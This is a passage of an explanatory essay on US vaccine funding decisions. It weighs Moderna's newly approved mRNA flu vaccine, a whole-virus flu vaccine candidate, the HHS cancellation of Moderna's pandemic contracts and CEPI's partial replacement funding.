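The claim about flu was already doubtful when Kennedy made it. Five weeks earlier, Moderna had announced the results of a trial with 40,805 participants aged 50 or over. Those who received its mRNA flu vaccine had 26.6% fewer cases of flu than those who received a standard-dose shot (Pharmaceutical Executive, *FDA Approves Moderna's mRNA-Based Flu Vaccine*, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to review the vaccine in February 2026 but reversed that decision eight days later (BioSpace, *FDA Reverses Course on Moderna’s mRNA Flu Shot Application, Promising August Decision*). Its outside advisers voted 9–0 in favour in June (Myshko, *FDA approves first mRNA-based flu vaccine*, 2026), and the FDA approved the vaccine in August for people aged 50 or over.

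This doesn't settle the case for mRNA. The trial didn't compare the vaccine with the stronger-than-standard flu shots that American health authorities recommend for people over 65. The vaccine is also seasonal rather than universal. In October 2025, Moderna's mRNA vaccine against cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can harm babies in the womb, failed in a large trial.

There is much less evidence for the whole-virus vaccine. It protected mice and ferrets against several strains of flu. Researchers plan to deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to the virus in a trial of 129 people, with a listed start date of 23 June 2026 (Clinical Trials Finder, *BPL-1357 Against H1N1 Influenza Virus Challenge*). The department hopes for approval in 2029.

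The funding rule fits types of vaccine only loosely, because a type of vaccine is a technology rather than a series of theories. But developers of mRNA vaccines do share a core idea, and trials have confirmed their predictions for COVID-19, respiratory syncytial virus and flu. Given that record, a funder following the rule would have given mRNA most of the money and kept a reserve for whole-virus and other vaccines. The rule therefore supports funding the whole-virus work in stages, with a small trial in people before spending anything like $500 million. It doesn't support a ban on new mRNA projects. Even a funder who thought mRNA had stalled, because protection against infection fades, should have diversified and kept mRNA as one of the options.

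The best defence of the decision, which HHS didn't give, is that private investors already pay for mRNA vaccines that have a market. Blackstone, an investment firm, agreed in 2024 to put up to $750 million into Moderna's flu programme. A public agency might therefore leave the leading approach to companies and spend its own money on neglected alternatives, as one of the five agencies in the earlier example did. That argument works for seasonal flu, but BARDA's money for pandemic vaccines is much harder to replace because hardly anyone buys a vaccine for a pandemic that hasn't started.

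Something close to a test of this had already begun in May 2025, when HHS cancelled contracts worth about $760 million with Moderna for vaccines against H5 bird flu and other potential pandemic viruses. CIDRAP's *HHS cancels funding for Moderna’s candidate H5 avian flu and pandemic vaccines* reports that Moderna announced the cancellation together with encouraging early results for the H5 vaccine. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funder of vaccine research, later agreed to pay $54 million for a final-stage trial of that vaccine, according to KIVI-TV. In June 2026 it also offered up to $9.7 million for a rival H5 vaccine made from protein nanoparticles, as reported in CIDRAP's *Quick takes*. With less than a tenth of the money that HHS withdrew, CEPI kept Moderna's H5 vaccine in development and supported an alternative, but its funding doesn't cover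 the other pandemic vaccines in the cancelled contracts.
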